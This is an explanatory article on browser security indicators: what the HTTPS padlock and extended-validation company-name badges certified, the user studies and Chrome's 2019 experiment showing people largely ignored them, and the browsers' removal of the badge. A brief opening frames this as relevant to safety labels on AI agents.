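# Removing reassuring security indicators: the browser padlock, extended-validation badges and what they imply for safety badges on AI agents

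## What the padlock and the verified company name certified

A browser security indicator is a symbol or label, usually in or beside the address bar, that describes the connection to a website. The best known is the padlock, which browsers have shown on encrypted connections since the 1990s. From 2007, browsers also showed the legal name of the company behind some sites, often in green. Chrome and Firefox removed the company name from the address bar in 2019, and Chrome replaced the padlock with a settings icon in 2023. Browsers now mark insecure connections instead.

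Some makers of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, label them "protected" or offer a "safe mode". Whether the browser makers' experience applies to those labels depends on why they removed the padlock. Part of the explanation is that the padlock certified much less than many people supposed.

The padlock showed that a connection used HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange pages. Under plain HTTP, anyone who handles the traffic, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, can read it. They can also change it, for example by inserting advertisements or replacing a download with a malicious one. HTTPS makes the data unreadable to eavesdroppers and lets the browser detect and reject altered data. It also lets the browser verify that the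 machine at the other end belongs to the domain in the address bar. Without that check, the browser could encrypt a password and send it to an impostor.

All of this concerns the connection. The site's operator receives the data in readable form and can do anything with it, and HTTPS works as well for a swindler as for a bank. *Certified Malice* (2017), a post on the browser blog text/plain, explains that a browser can detect whether an HTTPS connection is present and free of errors, but cannot determine how secure the destination is or how its owners do business. Users want to know whether the site is safe, and no browser can truthfully tell them that it is.

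### How a browser checks a certificate

A site identifies itself with a certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules agreed by browser makers and certificate issuers, define a certificate as an electronic document that uses a digital signature to bind a public key to an identity. The site's operator keeps a matching private key secret and uses it to make digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can verify that a signature was made with that private key. An organization called a certificate authority checks the site's claim to a domain or identity, then signs the certificate. Browser and operating-system makers decide which authorities to trust and ship those authorities' "root" certificates with their software.

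When a user opens an HTTPS address, roughly the following happens, in an order that varies between versions of the protocol:

1. The server sends its certificate, which contains a public key, one or more domain names, a start date, an end date and an authority's signature.
2. The browser compares the domain in the address bar with the names in the certificate.
3. It checks that today's date lies between the start and the end date.
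4. It checks the authority's signature. Usually an intermediate authority has signed the site's certificate and a root authority has signed the intermediate's, so the browser follows the signatures upwards until it reaches a root that it already holds.
5. It may check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for example because somebody stole the private key. Authorities publish signed lists of revoked certificates, and browsers differ in how thoroughly they consult them.
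6. The server signs data from this particular connection with its private key, and the browser verifies the result against the public key in the certificate. Certificates are public, so an impostor can copy one, but the copy fails here without the private key.
7. Browser and server settle on fresh keys for the session and encrypt what follows.

If the names differ, the certificate has expired or the signatures don't lead to a trusted root, the browser shows a full-page warning. If everything passes, the page loads, and browsers of the padlock era also displayed the padlock. The browser checks names, dates and keys, but not the content of the page.

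### Domain validation and extended validation

What a certificate assures therefore depends largely on what the authority checked before signing it. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google researchers, noted that for most websites the authority confirmed only that the applicant controlled the domain. The result is a domain-validated certificate.

To check who controls a domain, the authority gives the applicant a random value to place either in a file at an agreed location on the site or in the domain's entry in the DNS, the internet's directory of names. The authority then looks for the value there. Since June 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's rules have required it to repeat the look-up from at least four remote points on the network, each at least 500 km from the others, so that an attacker who has diverted traffic in one place cannot easily deceive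 it. This is a serious check, and the rules keep getting stricter, but it establishes only that the applicant was the domain's registrant or had control over it on the date of issue, as the Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements* puts it.

No person has to take part in issuing the certificate, so it can be free. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that began in 2015, gives its certificates away, as heise online's *Web PKI* confirms. They last 90 days by default, or optionally six, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. From March 2029, industry rules will limit all such certificates to 47 days. Software on the server handles the renewals. Frequent renewal makes the proof of control more recent, but the certificate still proves only control.

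An extended-validation (EV) certificate also ties the domain to a legal entity, and people do much of the checking. The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026) require the authority to verify the applicant's legal, physical and operational existence. The authority matches the company's formal name against the official register, confirms a real business address rather than a post-office box, and checks that the business is active. If the usual databases do not list the address, somebody must visit the premises and photograph the exterior and the reception area, unless a lawyer or accountant vouches for the premises in a letter that the authority verifies. The authority must also confirm that the people who signed the request had the power to do so and consult government lists of prohibited parties. For a partnership or a sole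 trader, a principal must present identity documents face to face. Finally, a second person, who collected none of the evidence, reviews the whole file for discrepancies. The authority may reuse most of this evidence for 398 days.

Thompson and colleagues put the delay in getting an extended-validation certificate at days or weeks. They say the certificate also costs more because of the human checks, but they don't give a figure. The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* gives the same reason for the higher price.

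Applicants who paid for an extended-validation (EV) certificate got a stronger check of their organisation, but hardly a stronger check of their domain. The CA/Browser Forum's *Final Validation Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2026) record Rich Smith making this point in a discussion of how long a certificate authority may rely on an old domain check. Another participant, Ben Wilson, was uneasy because an EV certificate involves both identity and domain control. The version of the EV guidelines in force since 13 August 2026 uses the time limit for domain checks set by the ordinary rules.

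The CA/Browser Forum states in its guidelines that EV certificates concern the identity of their holder and "not [...] the behavior of the Subject". It expressly disclaims any assurance that the holder obeys the law, deals honestly or is "safe" to do business with. In the same document, it lists as secondary purposes helping to establish a business's legitimacy and making phishing harder. (Phishing is the imitation of a trusted site or sender to obtain passwords, money or data.) These positions are only just compatible. A swindler who has to register a company, supply an address and sign a contract leaves a trail for the police, which is a real deterrent. But it works before the visitor arrives or after the money has gone, and a visitor at the login page learns very little from it.

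### The marks and their kinds

Josh Aas, who directed the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, wrote in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (2015) that when HTTPS was new in the 1990s, people regarded it as special protection for particular sites, such as online banks and shops that took credit cards. The padlock made sense then because few sites needed encryption, most of those that did handled money, and the icon showed customers that their card numbers would be encrypted in transit. By 2015, Aas argued that almost every website should have HTTPS, in which case the padlock would no longer distinguish one site from another.

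The company name came later. Certificate authorities began to offer EV certificates in 2007. The revision history in Entrust's *Certification Practice Statement for Extended Validation (EV) Certificates* (2016) shows an initial release in January 2007 and an update for version 1.0 of the EV guidelines that August. Internet Explorer 7 was the first browser to give the certificates their own display. Other browsers followed, typically showing the legal name and country beside the web address. Small laboratory tests soon cast doubt on whether anybody used this information. The name, or the green mark that some browsers showed instead, is the EV badge.

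Security indicators can be positive or negative. A positive indicator appears when a stated security condition is met, as the padlock did when the connection was encrypted and the certificate in order. A negative indicator appears when the condition is not met, like Chrome's "Not secure" label beside the address of a plain HTTP page. Indicators can also be passive or active. The EV badge was passive because a user could overlook it and carry on. An active warning stops the user until they choose what to do, like the full page that a browser displays in place of a site whose certificate has expired. The two distinctions are independent, so an indicator such as "Not secure" can be both negative and passive.

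A positive security indicator protects visitors from a fraudulent site only if they notice that it is missing. On an honest site, it reassures people who were in no danger. Thompson and colleagues describe the EV badge as intended to work this way. Someone on a fake site sees no company name, remembers that there should be one, and leaves.

### A look-alike domain

Suppose a bank's website is at harbourbank.example, and a fraudster registers harbour-bank.example to collect its customers' passwords. The fraudster rents a server, leaves it empty and runs a free program that requests a domain-validated certificate. The authority supplies a random value, the program puts it in the agreed file, and the authority fetches the file and finds the value. The check correctly passes, because the fraudster does control harbour-bank.example.

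Two further checks might have stopped the request. The CA/Browser Forum requires authorities to scrutinize high-risk requests more closely. These may include names likely to be used for phishing, but each authority sets its own criteria. An authority can also check the domain against a list of known malicious sites, as Let's Encrypt did with Google's Safe Browsing service until January 2019. Netcraft, a company that tracks online fraud, considered this check ineffective because an automatically issued certificate is probably in place before the fraudster has uploaded anything to detect.

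The fraudster uploads a copy of the bank's login page and sends out the emails. When a customer follows the link, her browser finds that the address, harbour-bank.example, matches the name in the certificate, because the fraudster requested a certificate for that name. The certificate is in date, its signatures lead to a trusted root, and the server holds the private key, so the browser shows the same padlock as it does on the bank's real site. The customer can correctly conclude that nobody between her and harbour-bank.example can read what she types, but she may well conclude instead that she has reached her bank, or that somebody has inspected the site and found it sound. When she enters her password, the encrypted connection delivers it to the fraudster.

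If the bank had bought an EV certificate, its own site would have shown a legal name beside the padlock. An authority that followed the rules would not have given the fraudster a certificate in that name, so the fake site would have shown only a padlock. The customer would still have had to notice that the name was missing. She would also have had to know which name to expect, and this was not always obvious. Thompson and colleagues cite mint.com, a personal-finance site whose certificate bore the name "Intuit Inc."

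Aas thought certificate authorities were the wrong place to stop fraudulent sites, though he conceded that many people wanted authorities to refuse them certificates. Authorities see little of what a site contains, and the contents can change far faster than anyone can issue or revoke a certificate. A fraudster whom one authority turns away can try the next, so screening is only as strict as the laxest authority. Even a successful refusal has little effect on visitors, who see only that the padlock is missing. Aas preferred to leave this protection to browsers, which can check a page against a list of reported phishing sites during the visit and put an active warning in front of it, whatever the state of its certificate.

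## The extended-validation badge and its early tests, 2007 to 2018

The EV badge had a more ambitious purpose than the padlock. The CA/Browser Forum's *About EV SSL* lists two primary objectives for an EV certificate. The first is to give browser users "reasonable assurance" that a specific legal entity, identified by name, business address, place of incorporation and registration number, controls the website. The second is encryption, which an ordinary certificate provides just as well. Help against phishing is a secondary purpose, though Thompson and colleagues note that Microsoft and Mozilla gave similar reasons for building the badge into their browsers.

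Certificate sellers also had to satisfy the shops that bought from them. Tec-Ed's *VeriSign Extended Validation Research Study* (2007), a white paper on how online shoppers reacted to the green address bar, lists two goals for EV certificates: more confidence in online purchases and less phishing. A shop that sells more because of its badge benefits even if the badge never protects anyone from a fake shop. Some critics thought EV certificates existed only to make money. When Thayer (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, relayed Mozilla's plan to remove the badge from Firefox's address bar, Peter Gutmann replied that VeriSign's requirements for EV certificates in 2008 were practically identical to those for its "Class 3" certificates in 1996. He may be right that the authorities had let cheap certificates drive prices down and then invented a new grade to restore the old prices, but a badge sold for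 profit can still work.

The badge could protect a visitor to a fake site only if she knew that the genuine site had one, looked where the browser would show it, noticed that it was missing, and left. Most sites had no EV certificate, so a missing badge usually did not mean that a site was fake, and people got used to ignoring its absence as they browsed.

### Seeing the badge and understanding it

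Sobey, Biddle and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring User Reactions to New Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates*, measured whether people looked at the browser's identity indicators. Their 28 participants, mostly undergraduates, visited seven imitation online computer shops, noted the prices of three items in each, and rated from 1 to 10 their willingness to buy there with their own credit card. An eye tracker recorded their gaze every 20 milliseconds. Some shops appeared in a test version of Firefox 3, which kept its identity information behind a clickable area to the left of the address. Others appeared in a version the researchers had altered to show a white button with three small lights. One green light meant no certificate or a self-signed one, two meant an ordinary certificate, and three meant an EV certificate.

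Nobody noticed Firefox's own indicator. Fifteen people noticed the button with the lights, but only three used it in deciding how far to trust a shop, and nobody clicked on it. A hint helped a little. Of the 14 participants whose instructions mentioned "trust in the site's authenticity" among other points of interest, 9 noticed the button, compared with 6 of the other 14. The 13 people who never looked at a security mark spent 3.5% of their time looking at the browser's frame and the rest looking at the page. Several participants looked for reassurance in the page itself, in security logos and statements about card payments, which a fraudster can easily copy.

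The eye tracker showed that 11 participants looked at security marks during every task. These participants, the most attentive in the study, gave the shops an average rating of 3.41 without encryption, 5.50 with an ordinary certificate and 5.95 with an EV certificate. The difference between the two certificates was not statistically significant, and the costly check of a company's papers raised ratings little beyond the free or cheap check of its domain. Nobody had explained to the participants how the certificates differed, and Sobey and colleagues thought that education might help.

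The complete failure of Firefox's indicator is weaker evidence against the badge than it seems. The test version showed no company name until the user clicked, whereas Internet Explorer 7 turned its whole address bar green. Most participants also normally used a different browser, and the study included no phishing site.

People who do find the information may still misread it. Biddle, van Oorschot and colleagues (2009), in *Browser Interfaces and Extended Validation SSL Certificates*, tested this with 40 university students and staff. The researcher showed each participant pictures of Internet Explorer 7's certificate information panels and of panels the team had designed, all for an imaginary bank, so participants didn't have to find the information themselves. The researcher asked, among other things, whether data sent to the site was safe from interception on the way. All the certificates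 allow the same encryption, so Biddle and colleagues counted "yes" as correct whenever the site had a certificate.

| Certificate | Correct with Internet Explorer's panel | Correct with the redesigned panel |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by the site itself | 2 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Ordinary | 26 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Extended validation | 29 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

The new panels put identity and privacy under separate headings and avoided the word "encrypted", which several participants said they did not understand. The gain for ordinary certificates was not statistically significant, but the other two gains were. This is partly good news for the badge, because browser makers can fix poor wording. However, the redesign did not make people more certain about who owned the site, and ownership was the one thing an EV certificate was supposed to add.

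Biddle and colleagues also found wording that made legitimate sites look untrustworthy and could lead users to leave them. Firefox 3 showed customers of Wells Fargo, a large American bank with an ordinary certificate, a message that they had reached wellsfargo.com, "which is run by (unknown)".

### Fake sites and the green address bar

Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, tested whether the badge helped people tell genuine sites from fake ones. In September 2006, 27 people from the Seattle area used Internet Explorer 7 to explore the PayPal and Bank of the West sites, then judged whether each of 12 sites was genuine. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group saw the green address bar on the genuine sites and had read about it in the browser's help file, another saw the green bar without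 an explanation, and a control group never saw it.

Some of the fakes used look-alike domains, such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Others used a "picture-in-picture" attack, in which the web page contains a drawing of a browser window that seems to show the bank's real site. The researchers' drawing had an address bar, a padlock that showed false certificate details when clicked, and a false report that the site was not suspicious. Users could drag the fake window, but only within the page.

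Participants accepted the look-alike domains as genuine 48% of the time when no warning appeared, and the drawn windows 63% of the time. The green bar gave no significant protection against either. Nobody in the group given no explanation reported using the colour of the address bar, and only four people in the trained group did. Three participants rejected all the drawn windows. Two had tried a browser feature the imitation lacked, and the third refused to trust any pop-up window.

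Training seems to have done some harm. People who had read the help file accepted the drawn windows more often than the control group. The file also described the browser's phishing filter, and several of these readers came to expect a warning on every phishing page. When none appeared, they assumed the page was genuine and disregarded the missing green bar. The same belief helped them correctly accept a real PayPal page that confused other people, so they had become more trusting in general rather than better at judging. The result is fragile, with 27 people in three groups (p = 0.042), and the design could not separate the effects of reading about the badge and about the filter. Jackson and colleagues planned another study to separate them.

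The warnings did better than the badge. When a yellow "suspicious page" warning appeared, acceptance of look-alike domains was much lower, at 11%, and nobody accepted the site that the filter blocked outright. However, the participants knew their task was to find fakes. In ordinary life they would have been thinking about their money or their shopping, so Jackson and colleagues regarded their figures as an upper limit on how well the indicators would work.

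Phillip Hallam-Baker (2007), of the certificate company VeriSign, answered on a mailing list of the web-standards body W3C that the drawn window attacked Internet Explorer's presentation of EV certificates, not the certificates themselves. He also doubted that he would be fooled by a browser within a browser that had opened from an email. George Staikos (2007), of the KDE software project, replied that only a browser with a customizable appearance could possibly defeat the trick, unless users studied how the window related to those around it.

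Hallam-Baker had a point, since a drawn browser window can fake a padlock or a web address as easily as a badge. But his point doesn't explain the results for look-alike domains, where the browser was real and the green bar was missing. People who had seen the bar on the genuine site did no better there than those who had not. People also continued to have trouble spotting phishing sites as browsers changed. In *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015), participants who were asked to pick out phishing sites detected only 53% of them.

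### Bank customers who carried on

People risk nothing when they judge a website in a test, so *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) examined what they would do with a password. The study recruited 67 customers of a single bank around Harvard University and gave them online banking tasks, such as finding the date of the last statement. Some participants used their own accounts, while others played a doctor with a test account. The study ran on Internet Explorer 6, which had no EV badge, so its evidence on the badge is indirect.

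As the tasks went on, the researchers removed one reassurance after another:

1. They removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser. All 63 participants whose behaviour the researchers could confirm typed their passwords.
2. They removed the customer's "site-authentication image", a picture that each customer had chosen and that the bank displayed before asking for a password. Of the 60 confirmed participants, 58 went on, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts.
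3. They replaced the password page with a full-page warning that advised against continuing. Of 57 participants, 30 went on, including 8 of the 22 with their own accounts.

The picture is the closest thing in this experiment to an EV badge, and customers had more reason to notice its absence than they would an EV badge's. They had chosen it themselves, and the bank had repeatedly told them not to log in without it. The researchers had also excluded people who didn't know about the feature or had never used it. Nearly all the participants still typed their passwords when the researchers replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. The notice gave people an innocent explanation for the missing picture, but a fraudster could put up the same notice.

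A reassuring mark can even lead someone to ignore a warning. One participant said he eventually ignored the warning page and entered his password because he then saw his proper picture.

The draft caused an argument as soon as it appeared. Shostack + Friends Blog's *More On Secure Banking* (2007) pointed readers to three replies, one of them titled "Bad Studies, Bad!" Another was *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* by Andrew Patrick (2007), who later worked on both of the Carleton University studies of EV indicators described above. He liked the research but thought it exaggerated how often people ignore security indicators, because people in experiments try to please the researcher, finish the task and obey whoever seems to be in charge. Here the task was online banking in a university classroom, and anyone who refused to log in failed it. The risks also rose in small steps,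 which people accept more readily than one large risk.

Patrick also objected to the sample. Three people had refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, and five more had said they could not remember their login details, which may have been a polite excuse. The most cautious customers might therefore have excluded themselves. Alan Schiffman, who worked with one of the researchers and had reviewed the paper, replied in the comments that people forget passwords all the time, and that someone who dislikes being watched does not necessarily check for padlocks.

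Even if all eight missing participants had joined the own-account group and refused to log in when the picture disappeared, 23 of the 33 people in that group, or 70%, would still have typed their passwords. The effect of classroom pressure is harder to correct for. Patrick proposed a better test, in which people would log in to their bank as one step in drawing up an investment plan. But even he expected little from any method that relies on people noticing a difference while they do their banking, so the dispute was mostly about how large the failure was.

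Schechter and colleagues found that participants using their own accounts behaved more securely than those playing a role, which is another reason for caution about laboratory figures. They also warned against using the results to rank the three indicators, because every participant saw them in the same order. More people stopped at the warning page than at the missing picture, but by then they had seen two other signs of trouble.

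### Two real companies with misleading names

All these studies asked whether people would use the company name. Two demonstrations raised doubts about whether the name would help those who did.

The security researcher James Burton registered a company called "Identity Verified" and obtained an EV certificate for it. When a browser correctly displayed that name, visitors could have mistaken it for the browser's own assessment of the site. The effect would have been worst in Safari, which at that time showed the company name in the address bar instead of the domain, so visitors would have had no web address to make them suspicious.

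Around the end of 2017, Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in a different US state from the well-known American payment company Stripe, and obtained an EV certificate for it. Troy Hunt's *Extended Validation Certificates are (Really, Really) Dead* puts the cost at $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, and the time at less than an hour. An EV check could take days or weeks, but evidently did not always take that long.

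Neither man had to lie to the certificate authority, because both companies existed, were active and had authorized their requests, as the rules required. Meeting these requirements did not ensure that a name couldn't be mistaken for a browser's message or for a more famous firm. In the United States, companies register with individual states, so two firms in different states can lawfully have the same name. Carroll's certificate included his company's state of incorporation and registration number, which distinguished it from the payment firm. But browsers typically displayed only the name and the country, which were the same for both.

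Certificate authorities handled the problem inconsistently. Comodo CA, which had issued Carroll's certificate, revoked it, then apologized and blamed an employee outside senior management. DigiCert had refused him a certificate for Stripe because of unspecified "risk factors". An applicant's success could therefore depend on which authority he asked. Mozilla noted in its August 2019 announcement that 18 months had passed without any change to address the problem.

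Jakob Bohm, who opposed Mozilla's plan on its mailing list, wanted browsers to keep the badge and thought the problem was how they displayed it. He complained that Firefox left out the state and locality, which would have put the name in context. Including them would have distinguished the two companies named Stripe, but a customer would also have had to know where her payment company was incorporated. Thompson and colleagues later ran a survey to test whether people reacted even to a wrong country. Bohm conceded that banks and card companies had greatly weakened the badge by using certificates in the names of obscure subsidiaries.

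Burton and Carroll showed what the rules permitted, but they did not show that criminals did it. Gutmann claimed in the same discussion that criminals could simply buy EV certificates for websites, but the offer he attached as evidence was for certificates used to sign software.

### Safari removes the company name

Apple was the first browser maker in these disputes to remove the company name. In 2018 it removed the name from Safari on the iPhone and iPad, and then on the Mac with the Mojave version of its operating system. Apple did not mention the change in its release notes, according to Thompson and colleagues, but people discussed it on Twitter and technical blogs.

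Hunt reports that Apple cited research and customer input, and said that an organization's name is not tied to the user's intended destination as a domain is. The argument was stronger for Safari because it had been showing the company name in place of the domain. After the change, Safari still coloured the domain green if the site had an EV certificate, but a visitor to a site run by "Identity Verified" could now see its web address.

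## Chrome's 2019 experiment and the removal of the badge

The early tests of the EV badge each involved a few dozen people in artificial conditions, using browsers that had gone out of use by 2019. Google ran a test that no university could, removing the badge for a very large number of Chrome users during their ordinary browsing and comparing their behaviour with that of users who still had it. Thompson and colleagues, all Google employees, published the results in August 2019, the same month Chrome and Firefox announced that they would remove the badge.

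### Two groups of Chrome users

The experiment ran from 15 to 28 January 2019 on Chrome's stable channel, the version that most people use. Google randomly assigned 1% of users to see only a padlock on sites with EV certificates, and another 1% to a control group that still saw the company name. Each group contained millions of clients, or installations of the browser. The only notice of the change was a message in the developer console, a panel for web developers that was opened on about 2% of clients during the experiment.

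Chrome reports counts of certain events to Google unless the user opts out. Thompson and colleagues picked events that might become more or less common if people felt less sure of a site. Someone who noticed the company name was gone might close the tab, press the Back button, leave a login form empty or decline Chrome's offer to fill in saved card details. The counts measured actual behavior, whereas earlier researchers had asked people what they would do.

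The table gives the main results. The last column shows the difference between the groups, in percentage points for every measure except time, and the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences consistent with the data.

| Measure | With badge | Without badge | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to EV pages, as a share of all page visits | 6.18% | 6.18% | 0.00 (−0.03 to +0.03) |
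| Time on EV pages | 2,610 seconds | 2,622 seconds | +12 seconds (−156 to +180) |
| Visits that ended with a closed tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.03) |
| Downloads started, per visit | 3.77% | 3.44% | −0.33 (−1.05 to +0.38) |
| Forms submitted, per visit | 43.45% | 43.49% | +0.04 (−0.30 to +0.37) |
| Card details filled in, per suggestion shown | 55.52% | 55.91% | +0.39 (−1.21 to +1.99) |
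| Page Info opened, per page load | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.23 (−0.24 to −0.22) |

A bug spoiled the first measurements of time, so that row uses data from 15 to 28 May.

Forms and cards matter most, because a phishing site needs its visitors to type something. With the badge, users submitted about 435 forms per 1,000 visits to EV pages, and the interval includes a loss of at most about 3 of those forms when the badge disappeared. Users with the badge accepted about 555 of every 1,000 offers to fill in a saved card, and the loss there could be at most about 12. The laboratory studies had not found that the badge helped, but they were too small to exclude a moderate effect. The Chrome data are enough to exclude a moderate effect, at least on average across all the sites with EV certificates.

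Users did open Page Info much more often with the badge, on 1 page load in 400 compared with 1 in 5,000 without it. This panel opens when the user clicks the icon beside the web address, and clicking the company name in the badge opened it too. Users who opened it without the badge were much more likely to do something there, such as inspect the certificate (5.52%, against 0.74% with the badge). But the two groups differed little in how often they took these actions per page load. Users inspected the certificate on 0.0022% of page loads with the badge and 0.0017% without it, so most of the extra openings evidently led to no further action.

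Thompson and colleagues offer two explanations for the clicks and could not decide between them. People may have clicked the badge by accident because it was large, or they may have noticed it and been curious without letting it influence their decisions. In the discussion Thayer had opened on Mozilla's security mailing list, Tadahiko Ito suggested that people who care about a site's identity have a reason to click a company name and little reason to click a plain padlock. Ito may be right about some of the clicks. If so, these people were content with a glance at the panel, since the badge did not clearly increase the number who went on to open the certificate.

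### The one site that lost visits

The researchers also analysed the 20 EV sites that Chrome users visited most. For each site, they measured the number of visits, an "engagement" score (which rises as a user clicks, scrolls or types) and the change in that score per visit. The data came only from people who had agreed to sync their browsing history with Google, on average tens of thousands in each group for each site.

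Three measures on 20 sites make 60 tests. Researchers commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so 60 tests of a badge with no effect would still yield about three significant results. Thompson and colleagues therefore also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A difference on any one site then counted as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than about 0.08% of the time. They made the same correction for the 19 tests in the main experiment. The drop in Page Info openings was still significant by a wide margin, but two small differences in what people did inside the panel no longer were.

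Six of the 20 sites showed a significant difference at the ordinary 5% level. Five had fewer visits without the badge, and the sixth had a slightly larger rise in engagement per visit. Only one site's difference remained significant after the correction. Its average fell from 18.57 visits per user to 14.31, a drop of 4.26 (95% interval 2.20 to 6.32).

The researchers describe this as a small effect, because visits vary so much between users that the gap is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The owner of a site that lost 23% of its visits might not consider that small. However, there are reasons to doubt the loss. The count doesn't adjust for how much each person browsed, so a group that happened to browse less that fortnight would show falls on several sites at once, as the data do. The share of EV pages in all visits, which does account for total browsing, did not change. The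 researchers also withheld the names of the sites, so nobody outside Google can look for an explanation specific to those sites, such as a bank having told its customers to check for the name.

If the loss of visits was real, some people do react to a missing badge, but they had no reason to avoid this site, which was honest.

### What people saw in the surveys

Google could not ethically show real users a false company name, so Thompson and colleagues tested deception with pictures in online surveys. One survey tested whether people would notice the right company name from the wrong place, the problem Ian Carroll had exposed with his certificate for a second "Stripe, Inc". The researchers showed PayPal's login page to 592 people in the United States and HSBC's to 650 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw the company name with the correct country code, no code, or the code for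 Mexico, Russia or Brazil, and rated how comfortable they would feel logging in.

The country code made no significant difference to participants' comfort in either country. "Very comfortable" was the most common answer in every version, chosen by 56% to 68% of American participants and 44% to 56% of British ones. In each version, at most 8% of those who gave reasons mentioned a strange country code. One participant noticed it and still trusted the page, writing, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." People more often mentioned the padlock, the familiar look of the page or its tidy design. At most 2% mentioned the EV certificate.

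Another survey, of 290 people in the United States and 305 in the United Kingdom, compared Safari's designs before and after Apple removed the company name. Respondents' comfort did not differ significantly between the two designs. But among the Americans who explained their answer, 13% of those who saw the old design complained that they could not see the address, compared with 4% of those who saw the new one. Apple seems to have been right that some people wanted to see the domain.

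People may want to see a site's address and still be unable to read it correctly. In November 2018, the researchers showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The end of the address shows who controls the site, because the owner of tinyurl.com can put any words in front of it. Some participants saw Chrome's usual address bar, and others saw one of six designs that used colour or layout to draw attention to "tinyurl.com". Asked which website it was, 85% said Google and 13% correctly identified it from the address. No design significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in. One participant who felt very comfortable explained, "Because the URL looks like a Google page should."

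The participants were looking at pictures, so they risked nothing, and unlike people browsing at home, they had just been asked about their comfort. The researchers therefore think that browser indicators would influence real behaviour even less. The result for tinyurl.com is a problem for both sides of the later dispute. It is more evidence that people overlook what browsers put in the address bar, but removing the company name leaves users with the address, which most participants did not use.

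### What the experiment could not test

Google removed the badge from honest sites. To a visitor, this resembles a phishing site that copies the original exactly, has an address that raises no suspicion, and lacks only the EV certificate. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks may work differently. If a fake PayPal page had an obviously wrong address, the missing company name might prompt someone to check the address and discover the fraud. They answer that the badge was meant to help when the address was not enough. That describes its purpose fairly, but it doesn't settle whether the badge was also useful as a prompt to check the address.

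The experiment also removed the badge from every site at once. A customer who noticed that her bank's name was missing could check another bank's site, find its name missing too, and conclude that Chrome had changed. In a real phishing attack, other banks' sites would still show their names, so some people might react more strongly to an attack than to the experiment. They would first have to notice the missing name, though, and the laboratory studies give little reason to expect that.

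Chrome's counts also miss some reactions. The main measures would not have detected a wary user who typed a throwaway password or refused every request for permissions. Most of the measures are totals for all EV sites, so visits to other pages could mask a strong reaction on banking pages. The counts exclude people who opted out of reporting, who may well be more careful than average.

Finally, the researchers worked for Google, whose Chrome security team already wanted to show less about secure connections. An outsider cannot repeat the experiment without control of a popular browser. In the researchers' favour, they published the loss of visits on one site, which opponents could use against them, and their results agree with those of university researchers who had no stake in a browser.

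### Chrome 77 and Firefox 70

*Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) announced on 8 August that Chrome 77 would move the company name from the address bar to Page Info. The security team's main reason was that the badge did not appear to lead people to make safer choices, such as withholding a password. The badge also took up space, could prominently display confusing company names, and conflicted with the team's aim of presenting secure connections neutrally. Entrust, which sold EV certificates, told its customers to expect the release on 10 September.

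Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, conceded in its documentation of the change that no single study proved the badge completely ineffective or impossible to improve. The team relied on the research as a whole and on its own design principles. These grounds are separate, since someone who thought browsers should positively mark good sites could accept every number in the experiment and still want to keep looking for a badge that worked.

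Mozilla followed on 12 August, when Thayer and his colleague Johann Hofmann announced that Firefox 70 would move the name into the panel behind the padlock. They doubted that people notice when a positive indicator is missing, and they cited the misleading certificates that researchers had obtained. They also pointed to Chrome, Safari and Edge, which had already changed or were about to, but cited no experiment of Mozilla's own. Users could restore the name with a hidden setting. Eric Shepherd, who wrote Mozilla's technical documentation, was glad to see the badge go because it often left too little room for the address.

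Both companies said they were moving the name. Paul Wouters replied on Thayer's list that Mozilla was basically removing it, since only "a few geeks" would find it in the new place. The Chrome experiment supports his claim. When users had only a padlock to click, they opened Page Info on 1 page load in 5,000, and fewer than 1 user in 200 opened it at all during the experiment.

Firefox 70 came out on 22 October. Walsh (2019) complained the same day, in *Firefox removes UI for site identity*, that the release notes did not mention the change. Hofmann said this was an oversight, and Mozilla added the change to the notes. Kirk Hall, a defender of EV certificates, then asked why Mozilla had raised the subject on a public list, since in his view its staff had answered none of the 237 posts that followed. Mozilla replied that it had mainly wanted to tell people about the plan and the reasons for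 it. It said it had followed the debate without taking sides, and that nothing in the debate had changed its decision.

### Why phishing sites rarely had EV certificates

Much of the debate concerned the rarity of EV certificates on phishing sites, which both sides accepted. In the discussion under Thayer's announcement, Tim Callan, who had helped to write the original EV specification, cited a count of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites from February 2019. Of these, 3,349 had domain-validated certificates, 145 had certificates that involve a lighter check of the organisation than EV does, and none had an EV certificate. In another study he cited, EV certificates accounted for 0.4% of the certificates on phishing sites and 7% of those on harmless sites. Callan argued that people were therefore safer on sites with EV certificates and that Firefox ought to use this information.

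Eric Rescorla thought such figures were evidence against the badge. He argued that a fraudster who can fool people with a domain-validated certificate has no reason to buy anything better, and that if people trusted EV certificates more, some fraudsters would find them worth the money. Jonathan Rudenberg added that most banks had EV certificates and that fraudsters imitated banks all the time. Tom Ritter compared EV certificates with web addresses ending in .cfd, which apparently cost $16,000 to register. He expected little phishing on those addresses either, for the same reason.

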